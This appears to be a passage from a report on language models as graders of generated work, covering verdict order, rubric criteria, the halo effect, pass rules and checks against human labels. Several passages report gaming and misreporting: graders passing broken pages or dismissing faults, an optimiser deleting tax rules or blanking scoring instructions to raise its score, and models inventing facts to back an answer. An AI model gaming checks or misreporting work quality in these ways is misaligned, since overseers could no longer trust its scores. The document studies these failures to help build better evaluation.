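A direct test would compare the same model as a grader before and after the training in question. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) tried this, for a different purpose, with models that had only learned to predict text and their fully trained versions. The comparison failed because the text-prediction models couldn't grade. One with 8 billion parameters gave every piece of work either 0 or 10. Any difference between the two versions would mostly show that training had made the model able to grade. Comparing two later stages might be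 more informative, since a model that has learned from example answers can already follow grading instructions.

Training models to give agreeable answers is a plausible cause of leniency, but there is no direct evidence for it yet. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave harsh scores to the best conference papers, which suggests that modern training doesn't inevitably make models generous graders.

### Does the verdict come before the reasons?

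If the output format puts the score before the written reasons, the reasons cannot influence the score. Wahi thinks this happened in the first five rounds, when the grader would commit to a 4 and then justify it.

There is good evidence that graders' explanations can reflect something other than the work being graded. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had graders compare summaries, with labels marking which ones a language model had written. When they swapped the labels but not the texts, both the verdicts and the explanations shifted towards the labels. The effect was smaller when graders first wrote notes with quoted passages, then had to score from those notes alone without editing them. The study measured sensitivity to labels, so it doesn't show whether scoring from fixed notes would reduce false passes.

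But giving the verdict first explains leniency better than it explains why a grader lists real faults and still awards a pass. If a grader has already passed the bakery page and must then justify the pass, we would expect it to write that the page works well, not that nobody can buy bread.

The explanation is more plausible if a model can settle on its answer before it writes anything. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found that a simple classifier could often predict a model's final answer from its activations before it began its written reasoning. Altering those activations could change the answer. When the researchers pushed a model towards a wrong answer, it sometimes invented facts to support that answer. At other times it stated true facts and then gave an answer that didn't follow from them, much as a grader might list real faults and still pass the work. These models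 were answering questions rather than grading, so the parallel is only a hypothesis. If it holds, asking a grader for reasons first would help less than hoped. Consistent with this, Mao and colleagues' graders over-scored students even after reasoning through every step.

### Reasons first or verdict first

Wahi's sixth round moved the reasons before the score and kept the wording of the criteria the same. Exact agreement rose from 42.6% to 51.9%, and the average gap fell from 0.72 to 0.57 points.

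*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an apparently opposite result. The study tested two graders on answers from two small models in two fields, medicine and science, giving eight combinations. A third model then checked whether each critique supported its verdict. In seven of the eight combinations, critique and verdict agreed more often when the grader gave the verdict before the critique. That order also gave the highest accuracy in five of the eight.

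| | Wahi | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 54 codebases | Models' answers to medical and scientific questions |
| Verdict | Score from 1 to 5 | Yes or no on each criterion |
| Graders | A proprietary frontier model | Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B, both much smaller |
| Reference labels | Engineers for 15 codebases, a model for 39 | Majority vote of three models |
| Main measure | Agreement with the reference score | Agreement between critique and verdict |

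The different measures explain much of the contradiction. Suppose the grader passes the broken bakery page and then writes that every control works. Its critique supports its verdict, but both are wrong. A format can therefore raise consistency just by making the grader write comments that match its verdict. That hides the mismatch without correcting the false pass.

The error rates that Zhang and colleagues report fit this reading. Graders were more lenient when they gave the verdict first, accepting more of the criteria that answers met but also more of those that answers failed. For a developer mainly worried about false passes, both experiments support putting the reasons first, though smaller graders may then also reject more good work.

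The grader's size may also matter. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak grader can write a mistaken critique and then give the wrong verdict because of it. A stronger grader's critique is more likely to be right, so it should gain more from writing the critique first. No one has tested both orders on the same task with weak and strong graders and human labels.

Wahi's gain is also less secure than the percentages suggest. It amounts to five more codebases out of 54 than in round 5, the worst round, and three more than in round 1, and Wahi ran each round only once. Engineers had scored only 15 of the codebases. The other 39 scores came from a model tuned to come within 0.3 points of the engineers' scores on average, so part of the gain could reflect the grader becoming more like that model.

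### Scores or yes-or-no answers, together or one at a time

Zhang and colleagues also compared two ways of answering each criterion. In seven of the eight combinations, the critique matched the verdict more often when the grader answered yes or no than when it gave a score from 0 to 10. This makes sense, because a grader that has just written "the button does nothing" can easily answer a yes-or-no question about whether the button works. With a score, it also has to decide how many points to deduct, so it can note the fault and still give a 6.

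Neither format was more accurate overall. Scores made the smaller grader, Qwen2.5-3B, more accurate in three of its four combinations, but also more lenient. They made GPT-OSS-20B less accurate in all four. Scores seemed more stable when the researchers repeated the same request. But their measure favours scores because it treats a change from 6 to 7 as 90% agreement and a change from yes to no as 0% agreement.

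Scores were often more useful for training than yes-or-no answers. Two flawed answers that both get a "no" provide no basis for preferring one in training, while scores of 2 and 5 do. Models trained on scores did better in 10 of 16 comparisons. Graders that gave the verdict first also worked well for training, ranking first of three formats in 12 of 16 cases, even though they passed more answers that should have failed. A format that suits training may therefore be a poor choice for deciding whether a page is ready to publish.

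The last comparison was between judging each criterion in a separate request and judging them all in one. A single request is cheaper, but it lowered accuracy in seven of the eight combinations. With a single request, Qwen2.5-3B's critiques also matched its verdicts much less often. It became more lenient at every position in the list, especially the early and middle ones, so whether the "Order" button passed could depend on its place in the list. GPT-OSS-20B changed much less. A developer with a small grader has good reason to ask about the button and the layout separately, while one with a stronger grader can test whether a single request gives the same verdicts.

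## Breaking a vague standard such as beauty into criteria

A grader can click an "Order" button to check whether it opens an order form, but has no such test for whether a page is beautiful. Rajasekaran saw agents' worst self-praise in visual design. A developer can still split the question of beauty into smaller questions. Some have factual answers that a program can check, while others are still matters of taste, but narrower ones.

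One argument for splitting a standard into criteria is that a holistic grade is hard to give. Malaquias Jr. et al. (2026) argue in *Prosa* that judging one criterion is simpler than combining many qualities into one number, which hides the reasons for the grade and takes a strong model to do reliably.

### From liked and disliked pages to a list of questions

It is easier to derive criteria from example pages than from principles. The developer could collect twenty bakery websites and ask a few designers to sort them into good and bad. The collection should include pages that the generator built, because the grader will be judging pages with that generator's usual faults. Huang, Gao and colleagues (2026) worked partly this way in *FigmaEval*, which tested models on the design program Figma. They drew their 22 criteria from textbook usability principles and from faults that professional designers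 kept finding in the models' designs.

The developer then asks the designers for their reasons. "It looks cheap" is too vague to use, but "it looks cheap because the loaves are stretched and there are four fonts" contains two possible criteria. The developer turns each reason into a question that someone can answer by pointing at the page. Huang and colleagues make the grader name the screen and region that each score is based on. If a designer can't point to anything, the developer can ask "why?" again or keep the reason and acknowledge that it is a matter of taste.

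For the bakery, three of the results might look like this:

| Designer's reason | Question | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The bread looks squashed" | Do all photos keep their proportions? | A loaf cropped at the edge | A loaf stretched to fill a banner |
| "I don't know where to look" | Does one item stand out on the first screen? | One large photo above the order button | Three banners of equal size |
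| "It could be selling insurance" | Does anything besides the words and photos suit a bakery in particular? | Opening hours drawn as an oven dial | A stock template with bread photos |

The next problem is overlap between criteria. If a stretched photo lowers the scores for image quality, proportion and polish, the page loses points three times for one fault. Huang and colleagues therefore write boundaries into their criteria. One covers only whether users can find the main action on a screen, while another covers whether they would recognise it as a button. A fault counts under both only if it has two separate effects.

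The pass and fail examples show the grader what separates a pass from a fail. Huang and colleagues describe every score in words. Their scale for empty space runs from 3, for whitespace that suits the content, down to 0, for gaps so large that people can't browse the page properly. They also state that deliberate whitespace is fine, which keeps a grader from marking a page down just for being sparse. For a yes-or-no criterion, the most useful examples are probably a page that only just passes and one that only just fails.

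Models can draft lists of criteria. In *WebDevJudge*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had annotators compare pairs of web pages using yes-or-no checks written for each request. Annotators agreed with each other 92% of the time when people had written the checks and 90% when a model had.

Draft criteria can be too generic to separate good pages from bad, or so specific that a good alternative fails them. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the checks required a row of stars for rating a "Demonstration", and the page had the same row labeled "Presentation". A person accepted it, but the automated graders rejected it despite being instructed to accept equivalent features. A criterion should therefore describe a feature's purpose rather than its label, though a grader may still read it too literally.

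### Four criteria for a beautiful page

In the report for Anthropic, Rajasekaran replaced "is this design beautiful?" with four criteria:

- **Design quality** asks whether the page feels like a coherent whole, with colours, type, layout and images that together create a distinct mood and identity.
- **Originality** asks for evidence of deliberate choices. Unmodified stock components fail, and so do telltale signs of machine-made design such as purple gradients over white cards.
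- **Craft** covers technical execution, including spacing, contrast, colour harmony and a clear hierarchy of text sizes. Rajasekaran describes it as a check of competence rather than creativity.
- **Functionality** asks whether people can understand the page, find the main actions and complete tasks without guessing, regardless of how it looks.

Rajasekaran gave more weight to design quality and originality because Claude already did well on craft and functionality, but its pages were bland. Suppose the bakery page has its button repaired but keeps its stock template, and it gets 4 for design quality, 2 for originality and 8 each for craft and functionality. With equal weights, it averages 5.5. If design quality and originality count double, the average falls to about 4.7, and the generator can gain more by taking a risk with the design than by tidying the spacing.

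Rajasekaran gave the grader example designs with detailed score breakdowns to show it what the scores meant. The examples brought its judgments closer to Rajasekaran's preferences and reduced the drift in its scores from one round to the next.

The grader also used a live browser to move around the page, take screenshots and study them before it scored each criterion and wrote a critique. The generator used the critique to revise the page, and was told to refine its design if the scores were rising or to try a different style if they weren't. Each run had 5 to 15 rounds and could last four hours.

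Scores generally rose over the rounds and then levelled off. The designs also became more ambitious, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred one from the middle of a run to the last. In the most striking run, Claude was designing a website for a Dutch art museum. By the ninth round it had a polished, dark landing page, much as Rajasekaran expected. In the tenth it discarded that design and built a three-dimensional room with a checkered floor and paintings on the walls, where visitors moved between galleries through doorways.

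Other studies support showing the grader more than code. In *ArtifactsBench* (2025), a benchmark of interactive pages and small games, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored each result against a checklist. Its scores ranked pairs of results the same way as experienced front-end engineers 79% of the time without images and 91% of the time with three screenshots, taken before, during and after an interaction. A single screenshot of the opening screen may add much less. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 one along with the code, its agreement with people rose only from 69.6% to 70.3%.

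A grader that clicks through a page can make its own mistakes. Li and colleagues tested whether graders could tell if a page supported a particular task. When GPT-4.1 read the code and reported that a task was possible, it was right 72% of the time, compared with 82% for an agent that tried the task on the page. But the agent recognised only 70% of the possible tasks, while GPT-4.1 recognised 90%, because the agent sometimes got lost and wrongly concluded that the page didn't support the task. Graders also can't perceive some kinds of evidence. Claude can't hear, so its feedback on the music program it built for Rajasekaran was of limited use for judging musical taste.

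### What a program can check and what it can't

Rajasekaran's criteria differ in kind, and craft alone contains both extremes. Colour harmony is a matter of taste, while contrast is arithmetic. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, a widely used standard, define it as

contrast ratio = (L₁ + 0.05) ÷ (L₂ + 0.05)

where L₁ is the luminance of the lighter colour and L₂ that of the darker one, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. Black text on white has a ratio of 1.05 ÷ 0.05, or 21, and the guidelines ask for at least 4.5 for ordinary text. If the bakery prints its prices on white in a pale grey with a luminance of 0.40, the ratio is 1.05 ÷ 0.45, or about 2.3. The prices fail, however elegant the grey.

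In *AUV-Bench*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for more rules of this kind. They worked with three senior designers to write guidelines for seven areas of page design, then kept only the principles that a program could check on a finished page, which left 13 rules. For example, text of the same rank should be the same size, and comparable boxes should have equally rounded corners.

With rules like these, a developer could rewrite "does the design feel like a coherent whole?" as four checkable questions:

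- Do headings of the same rank share a font, size and weight?
- Do comparable boxes have equally rounded corners?
- Are the gaps between similar items equal?
- Do buttons of the same kind have the same colour?

A script can answer all four questions without a model's bias toward its own pages, and it will catch careless work. But it can't distinguish a dull page from a beautiful one. The stock bakery template would pass every check, because templates are consistent by design, yet it would lack the distinct mood and identity that Rajasekaran asked for. A page with one enormous hand-lettered heading might fail, even though the heading gives it character.

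A list made up only of checkable questions will tend to measure whatever is easiest to check. This also happened with Deng and colleagues' guidelines, which include imagery as one of seven areas, but none of the 13 rules concerns the choice or quality of images. The researchers used the rules to plant 1,209 faults in web pages, 713 of them in typography and only 39 in colour.

The alternative is to keep some questions of taste but narrow them, though people still disagree about the answers. Deng and colleagues had professional designers rate 1,395 pages from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, with a written description of each score. Agreement ranged from 0.33 for colour to 0.43 for layout on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

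Li and colleagues' annotators seem to have done much better, with agreement rising from 65% without the yes-or-no checks to 92% with them. But many of those checks were about whether the page did what the user had asked, which is easier to agree on than colour. Most of the gain came from ties. With ties left out, agreement rose only from 91.3% to 95.5%, so the checks mainly helped people decide whether a difference was large enough to matter.

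### Why the Anthropic experiment can't isolate the criteria

Rajasekaran's pages improved, but the criteria were only one of several changes. The separate grader, scored examples, live browser and many rounds of revision could each account for some of the improvement, and the report doesn't include a version of the design experiment that leaves out only the criteria.

The generator saw the criteria too. Even its first designs, made before it had any feedback, were noticeably better than designs made without such prompting, so the criteria worked partly as instructions for the generator. This helps developers who want better pages, but it isn't evidence that the criteria made the grader more accurate.

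Rajasekaran alone judged the results, after writing the criteria and choosing the scored examples. If the grader came to agree with Rajasekaran, this may show that a model can learn one person's taste, but it doesn't show that other people would like the pages.

A cleaner test would have the same models grade a fixed set of finished pages with and without criteria, then compare both sets of grades with the choices of people who didn't help write the criteria.

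### Do criteria bring graders closer to people's taste?

Huang and colleagues ran almost exactly this test. Eleven models designed apps and websites in Figma from the same briefs, and professional designers chose between pairs of results without knowing which model had made them. Three models then graded every design, each of them three times, and Huang and colleagues averaged the scores. They did this with three sets of instructions:

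| Instructions to the graders | Agreement with designers' choices | Agreement on the ranking of models |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 65.6% | 0.600 |
| Scores on six broad qualities | 71.2% | 0.733 |
| Scores on 22 detailed criteria | 76.6% | 0.764 |

The last column is Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The designs and the designers' choices were the same in all three rows, so the instructions are the most likely cause of the improvement. About half of it came from naming six qualities without describing them in detail. Eleven models form 55 pairs, so the further rise of only 0.03 in tau is about what we would see if one pair swapped places.

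This is good evidence that criteria help a grader judge design, but weaker evidence that they help it judge beauty. The designers considered completeness, organisation and usability as well as appearance. Only 2 of the 53 points available under the 22 criteria are for overall visual appeal, and no criterion directly covers originality, so a bland but tidy bakery page would score very well.

A second result suggests that the listed faults matter to designers. Huang and colleagues planted 20 types of fault from their criteria in Figma pages, had Claude Opus 5 repair them, and trained a small Qwen model on records of the repairs. In 100 comparisons on new tasks, designers preferred the trained model's work 90 times and the untrained model's twice. But the small model may have learned general design skills from Claude as well as how to avoid those faults.

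*WebVR* (2026) reports an even larger gain from criteria. Graders agreed with interface experts in 59–67% of cases without criteria, depending on whether they saw code, video or both, and in 77–87% with criteria. However, the task was to recreate a web page from a video, so good criteria could list what the original contained, and grading against them tests fidelity more than taste.

Criteria helped much less when graders compared two pages directly. Li and colleagues found that models agreed with people about as often when simply asked to pick the better page as when given detailed criteria, and reasoning models did better without the criteria. This is surprising because people had labeled the pairs using the same yes-or-no checks, which should have given models with the criteria an advantage.

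When the models graded one page at a time, the form of the criteria mattered more. GPT-4.1 matched people's preferences 65.0% of the time with the yes-or-no checks and 60.9% with a set of five-point scales. The checks were specific to each request, while the scales were the same for every page, so the yes-or-no format may not explain the whole difference. GPT-4.1 did better, at 70.3%, when it compared pages side by side. People reached 84.6%.

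The graders in *ArtifactsBench* often match people's judgments more closely than any of these, but the paper doesn't show whether criteria are the reason, because its graders always used a ten-part checklist. Its main experiments varied the images the graders saw.

Deng and colleagues tested graders on narrower questions of taste. Seven leading models and a panel of designers scored web pages on the same eight qualities. The models' rankings of the pages had an average correlation of 0.50 to 0.57 with the designers' average ratings. The designers also differed among themselves. Averages of three designers' ratings had a reliability of 0.637, which implies a reliability of about 0.37 for one designer. By a standard formula, another designer's ratings should correlate with that average at about √(0.37 × 0.637), or 0.49. This comparison is rough, but it suggests that the models matched the panel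 about as well as an individual designer would.

The same models may still miss the details that the criteria describe. When Deng and colleagues planted faults in pages, two Qwen models left their overall scores unchanged for 84% and 86% of them. Faults in typography lowered the typography score by less than 0.1 points on average. Many of the faults were mild, and people might not have changed their scores much either. But a grader that barely reacts to a typographical fault is of little use for checking whether a generator has fixed it.

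Graders did better when they could see the clean and damaged pages together. Claude Opus 5 picked out the damaged page about 91% of the time, but it correctly named the kinds of fault and located all of them in only 24.7% of cases. A model can evidently notice that one page is worse without being able to explain why, which may be part of why criteria add so little to a direct comparison.

### Originality and writing

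Originality is hard to grade partly because it depends on what else exists. *Design Creativity Bench* (2026) narrows it to repetition by having graders choose the pair of pages whose designs are more alike. Where people had a clear preference, Grok 4.6 agreed with them 88.5% of the time. The bakery's developer could use this comparison to check whether the generator produces the same page for every shop. But a page can differ from all the others and still be ugly, so the test covers only part of what Rajasekaran meant by originality.

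In creative writing, some of the best results come from examples without explicit criteria. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested graders on 2,480 pairs of Reddit stories with known human preferences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the untrained graders, agreed with people 73% of the time. Models trained on about 44,000 other pairs reached 78%. This shows that a model can learn something about readers' taste that nobody has written down as a list. It doesn't show that examples work better than criteria, because the comparison is between trained and untrained graders.

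Figures like these also depend on which disagreements the researchers leave out. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) uses writing samples that 11 professional evaluators scored for creativity, style and emotional resonance, after eight hours of training in how to apply the scales consistently. Even then, the set includes a pair only if at least two of three evaluators agreed on which text was better and the scores were at least a point apart. A grader will look more reliable on these pairs than on the close calls that come up in practice.

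### Is quality more than the sum of the criteria?

Teachers were arguing about grading by criteria long before language models could grade. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, objected that a fixed list can misrepresent the quality of a student's work. A teacher may find an essay brilliant although it is unremarkable on each criterion, or mediocre although it does well on all of them. The teacher may also notice something important that nobody would have thought to put on the list before reading that essay.

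The museum website could easily have scored badly on such a list. A developer who studied good museum sites might have asked whether the page has a clear menu and whether it scrolls smoothly. The site would have failed both criteria because it is a three-dimensional room that visitors navigate by walking through doorways.

In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), a small study, three readers marked 24 essays by models and 6 by students on 16 criteria. The models averaged 18 points more out of 100, and most of that lead came from formal features and organisation. The students had the highest or joint-highest average on both creativity criteria and on natural Korean phrasing, where the readers agreed only weakly. The total therefore favoured the qualities that were easiest to mark consistently.

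Huang and colleagues found a related problem in interfaces, where reasonable parts can combine into a confusing screen. The models differed less on welcome screens, which usually have one message and one button, than on dashboards and payment screens, where improving one element can spoil another. Long lists may cause further problems. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that a list lets graders ignore everything that isn't on it, and that adding criteria creates more ways for them to interfere with one another.

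A list of criteria can include one for the work as a whole. Under his design quality criterion, Rajasekaran asks whether the page is more than a collection of parts. Huang and colleagues include a criterion for overall polish and tell the grader not to subtract points again for local faults. Both keep the holistic judgment but confine it to one criterion, so it can't hide a fault such as a button that doesn't work.

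Another reply is to treat the list of criteria as unfinished. If a designer loves a page that the grader fails, the developer can look for what the list missed and add it. Scores from before and after the change are then no longer comparable, which is why Huang and colleagues forbid their graders to add criteria during a benchmark.

Sadler's objection also assumes an experienced teacher whose overall impression deserves more trust than a list of criteria. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the models agreed with designers more often when they scored separate criteria than when they gave an overall impression, so the list was an improvement even if it left things out. The objection is stronger when the grader already judges well without a list, as reasoning models seem to do when they compare two web pages directly.

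### The halo effect

Splitting a grade into criteria helps only if the grader judges each one separately. In the *halo effect*, which psychologists have studied in human raters since at least 1920, one strong impression affects every score. A grader impressed by the bakery's photographs might give the page 8 for design quality, then 8 for originality despite the stock template, and 8 for functionality despite the dead button.

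If the grader repeats one holistic grade for all four criteria, the weights also have no effect. When every criterion gets an 8, the weighted average is 8 whatever the weights are, so Rajasekaran's extra emphasis on originality would not change the result.

A halo effect is hard to prove, even when scores on different criteria rise and fall together. In *Generative AI Assisted Workflows in Architectural Conceptual Design* (2026), eight people scored building designs on three criteria, and the correlations between criteria ranged from 0.67 to 0.87. The paper presents this as support for averaging the criteria into one score. The correlations could equally come from a halo effect, or good architects may simply do well on all three criteria.

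*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tries to separate these explanations for 12 models that graded essays. The raw correlations between criteria were high, at 0.48 to 0.79, but good writers tend to be good at several things at once. The study therefore used a statistical model to estimate the score each essay should get on each criterion, then examined the differences between the actual and estimated scores. These differences will be correlated across criteria if a grader that is too generous to an essay on one criterion is also too generous to it on the others.

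That correlation averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across models. For trained human raters, it was almost zero on one set of essays and about 0.26 on another. When models and people scored the same essays on the same criteria, the models showed less halo, although they had seemed to show somewhat more overall. Halo in models appears to be real, but these results are not good evidence that it is worse than in people.

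The usual remedy is to ask about each criterion in a separate request, so that the grader can't see the scores it has already given. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses this as its main method for that reason. Separate requests may not be enough, because a grader that sees the whole page each time also sees the lovely photographs of bread, which could still influence every score. The developer can also show the grader only the evidence that each criterion needs. To judge whether the "Order" button works, for example, the grader needs a record of what happened when someone clicked it, and that record can leave out the photographs.

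## Setting the pass rule and checking the grader against people

Once a grader has judged each criterion, a developer can either ask it for an overall pass or fail, or have a program apply a fixed pass rule to its judgments. If the rule fails any page with a dead button, and the grader records that the bakery's "Order" button is dead, the page fails even if the grader rates the fault as minor. But the grader still has to click the button to find the fault.

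Psychologists compared the two options in human experts long before language models could grade. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled earlier research on hiring and university admissions. A fixed rule predicted people's later performance better than experts who combined the information in their heads, even when the experts knew the job and the organisation. For job performance, the rule improved prediction by more than 50%, according to the abstract on the blog Decision Science News. These findings are only loosely comparable to grading, because an employer can see how recruits perform, while a developer can check a verdict on beauty only against other people's opinions.

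A fixed rule also gives the same result for the same verdicts, whereas a model's overall score can change from one run to the next. Girrbach and colleagues point out that even small changes matter when most scores fall in a narrow range.

### Four pass rules for one page

Suppose the bakery has repaired its button, and the grader scores the page on Rajasekaran's four design criteria. It gives 5 out of 10 for design quality, 3 for originality, and 9 each for craft and functionality. The pass mark is 6.

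| Pass rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (5 + 3 + 9 + 9) ÷ 4 = 6.5 | Pass |
| Weighted average (0.35, 0.35, 0.15, 0.15) | 1.75 + 1.05 + 1.35 + 1.35 = 5.5 | Fail |
| At least 4 on every criterion | Lowest score is 3 | Fail |
| Plain average, capped at 3 if allergen information is wrong | 6.5 if it is right, 3 if it is wrong | Pass or fail |

Under the plain average, the page's tidy spacing makes up for its stock template. The weights make that harder, but they don't rule it out. If the page scored 9 for design quality and 1 for originality, its weighted average would be 6.2 and it would pass.

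With a minimum, a high score on one criterion can't make up for a low score on another, but this rule has weaknesses too. A page that scores 4 on every criterion passes, so the developer probably wants both a minimum and an average. The result can also depend on a single unreliable score. If the grader had given 4 for originality instead of 3, the page would have met the minimum, while the plain average would have risen by only 0.25.

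A cap suits a fault that is serious but hardly affects any score. Listing one spelt loaf as "gluten-free" might lower the page's functionality score by only one point, yet it could make a customer ill. Wahi's untested proposal for grading code uses such caps. If a second model verifies a critical memory leak, the robustness score can't exceed 2 out of 5, and the overall score can't exceed the score for any quality rated 3 or less. Leaving the grader to apply caps itself didn't help in Wahi's tuning rounds, but a program would apply them every time.

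With yes-or-no criteria, a developer can calculate whether the weights stop work that fails an essential criterion from passing. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) proposes a measure called failure score retention, the largest share of the score that work can keep after failing one core criterion and meeting all the others. A page whose only failure is a dead button keeps 75% of the score if there are four equally weighted criteria, and 96% if there are 27. If the pass mark is 80%, failing one criterion is enough to fail the work only when that criterion carries more than 20% of the weight. At most four criteria can carry that much, so a developer can't use weights to enforce more than four essential requirements.

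Some systems give no credit to an answer that fails an essential criterion. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, trained a model to answer questions about images and divided the criteria into essential and additional ones. An answer scores zero if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Otherwise, it gets the weighted sum of its scores on the criteria. *OG-Rank* (2025) uses a weaker rule. Its grader fills in separate checklists for qualities such as safety and format, and a failed critical check sets that checklist's score to the minimum of −3. The system then adds up the checklist scores, so a high score on another checklist can offset some of the loss.

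Fine adjustments to the weights may not be worth much effort. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and the grader's verdicts fixed while changing how it weighted and grouped them, and found no consistent improvement, though it didn't test whether a veto would help. Weights can also reflect how reliable a verdict is, as well as how much the criterion matters. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) points out that equal weights treat every verdict as equally reliable, although a grader can judge length far more reliably than tone. Rajasekaran's extra weight on originality makes sense if originality matters most, but it also gives more influence to one of the scores the grader is most likely to get wrong.

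### The arithmetic of requiring every criterion

Suppose a page must meet every yes-or-no criterion to pass, and the grader misses each failure half the time. A page with one failure then passes half the time. A page with three failures passes only if the grader misses all of them. This happens in 12.5% of cases (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) if the grader's errors are independent, and in 50% if it always misses either all three or none. A halo effect would push the figure towards 50%, because good photographs may lead the grader to miss every failure at once.

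The opposite error, a *false fail*, becomes more likely as the list grows. If the grader wrongly fails 4% of the criteria that a page meets, and the errors are independent, the chance that a faultless page passes all 27 criteria is

0.96²⁷ ≈ 33%

For 90% of faultless pages to pass, the false-fail rate on each criterion would have to be about 0.4%.

Allowing one failed criterion per page would raise the pass rate for faultless pages from 33% to 71%. But if the grader still misses half of real failures, this rule would also raise the pass rate for pages with exactly one real failure from 17% to 53%. The developer could limit the harm from this by allowing a failure only on minor criteria.

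The grader could instead recheck every failed criterion and record a fail only if the criterion fails both times. If the errors are independent, this cuts the false-fail rate from 4% to 0.16%, and 96% of faultless pages pass. But the grader now has to catch each real fault twice, so it misses 75% of them instead of 50%. The same model also tends to repeat its errors, so in practice both effects would be smaller.

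Yu and colleagues' trained grader judged 95.0% of criteria correctly and got every criterion right for 87.3% of answers. Answers had about 3.15 criteria on average, so independent errors would give roughly 0.95^3.15, or 85%. Before training, the same grader judged 71.7% of criteria correctly and got every criterion right for 51.9% of answers, compared with about 35% if errors were independent. Its errors before training therefore seem to have clustered in certain answers, though some of the gap may exist only because the number of criteria varied and short lists are easier to get completely right.

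### How Anthropic's coding agents used thresholds

Rajasekaran's coding experiment for Anthropic combined a long list of tests with a few strict thresholds. For the game maker, a planning agent expanded a one-sentence request into 16 features, which the generator built in ten stages. Before writing any code for a stage, the generator proposed what it would build and how to verify it. The grader reviewed the proposal, and the two revised it until they agreed. They agreed on 27 criteria for the third stage, which included the level editor.

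After each stage, the grader tested the running program against the agreed criteria and reported a bug wherever the behaviour differed. It also scored product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. Each had a minimum score, and the stage failed if any one fell below it. The generator then received detailed feedback on what had gone wrong.

Agreeing on the criteria first makes it harder for the grader to lower its standard to match what it finds. But the generator helps write its own test and could propose an easy one, which only the grader's review guards against. The 33% figure doesn't carry over directly, because the hard thresholds applied to the four broad scores, and the 27 criteria were the tests behind those scores. A false fail in this system also leads to another round of work rather than a final rejection.

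The grader needed several rounds of tuning. In each one, Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for places where its judgment differed from his own, and changed its instructions to correct them. A developer can see from the logs whether a grader skipped a test or found a fault and dismissed it, and this grader did both at first. But the report doesn't include results for the tuned grader on examples not used in the tuning, so its judgment on new work may have been worse than it looked.

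### Checking the grader on work it hasn't seen

Wahi measured that difference for the codebase grader. The grader's scores exactly matched human scores 80% of the time on the 15 codebases used for tuning, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 with the same instructions.

The full set includes the 15 tuning cases, so the result on the other 39 was probably lower. If the grader again matched 12 of the 15, it matched only 16 of the 39, or 41%. Overfitting, where the instructions come to fit the tuning cases rather than the task, may not explain the whole drop. The grader may also have scored differently from the model that supplied the other 39 reference scores. Fifteen cases are also too few for a precise estimate, since a result of 12 out of 15 has a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 93%.

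A better check starts with human labels. At least two people apply each criterion to work from the generator that the developer plans to use, without seeing the grader's verdicts. If they often disagree with each other on a criterion, it needs rewriting before their labels can be used to judge the grader.

The labels need checking too. In one of Wahi's contract tests, a bug in the import software labelled an agreement compliant, although a reviewer had commented that it lacked required tax clauses. The agent kept flagging the missing clauses and was marked wrong for it. Wahi's system also used an optimiser, a model that rewrites an agent's instructions to raise its score. The optimiser responded to these supposed errors by deleting the tax rules from the instructions, which made the agent worse even though its score improved.

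The sample also needs enough failing work, because the false-pass rate depends only on work that fails. Suppose a grader passes 2 of 10 broken pages. Its measured false-pass rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 51%. If it passes 20 of 100, the interval narrows to about 13% to 29%. Even a grader that catches all 30 broken pages in a sample could pass almost 10% of broken pages in the long run.

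Failing work may be scarce. If 7.5% of a generator's work fails, as in the study of comments on students' programs, a developer needs more than 1,300 examples to find 100 failures. Planting faults in good work is quicker, but those faults may be easier to spot than the generator's own, so separate rates for planted and natural failures are worth reporting.

Next, the developer divides the labelled work into a tuning set and a held-out set. The developer uses the tuning set for reading logs, changing instructions and trying different pass marks, and the held-out set to check whether the changes work on new cases. The check is only valid if nobody uses errors from the held-out set to make further changes. Wahi's system for tuning agents follows the same principle by fixing the division at the start, keeping the same proportion of passes and failures in both sets, and showing the optimiser nothing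 from the held-out set.

On Wahi's largest set, results improved by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 tuning cases and by 10.5 on the 19 held-out cases, which suggests that the improvement was real. Most of the other held-out sets had only four to eight cases, so a single case changed the result by 12 to 25 points. Wahi regards those results as little more than a check for gross failures.

### Which error rates to report

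Finally, the developer reports the false-pass and false-fail rates separately, for each criterion and for the overall verdict. A useless grader can still do well on the average gap between its scores and human scores. In one of Wahi's early experiments, the optimiser replaced all of the grader's scoring instructions with a placeholder. The software could no longer read the grader's output, so it recorded a 3 out of 5 for everything. The average gap fell from 0.96 to 0.92, because a constant 3 was closer to the human scores than the original grader's 4s and 5s. The system selected the empty instructions, and only a human check caught the mistake.

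Even separate error figures need care. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared several graders with the majority vote of three leading models on medical answers:

| Grader | Agreement | Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% |

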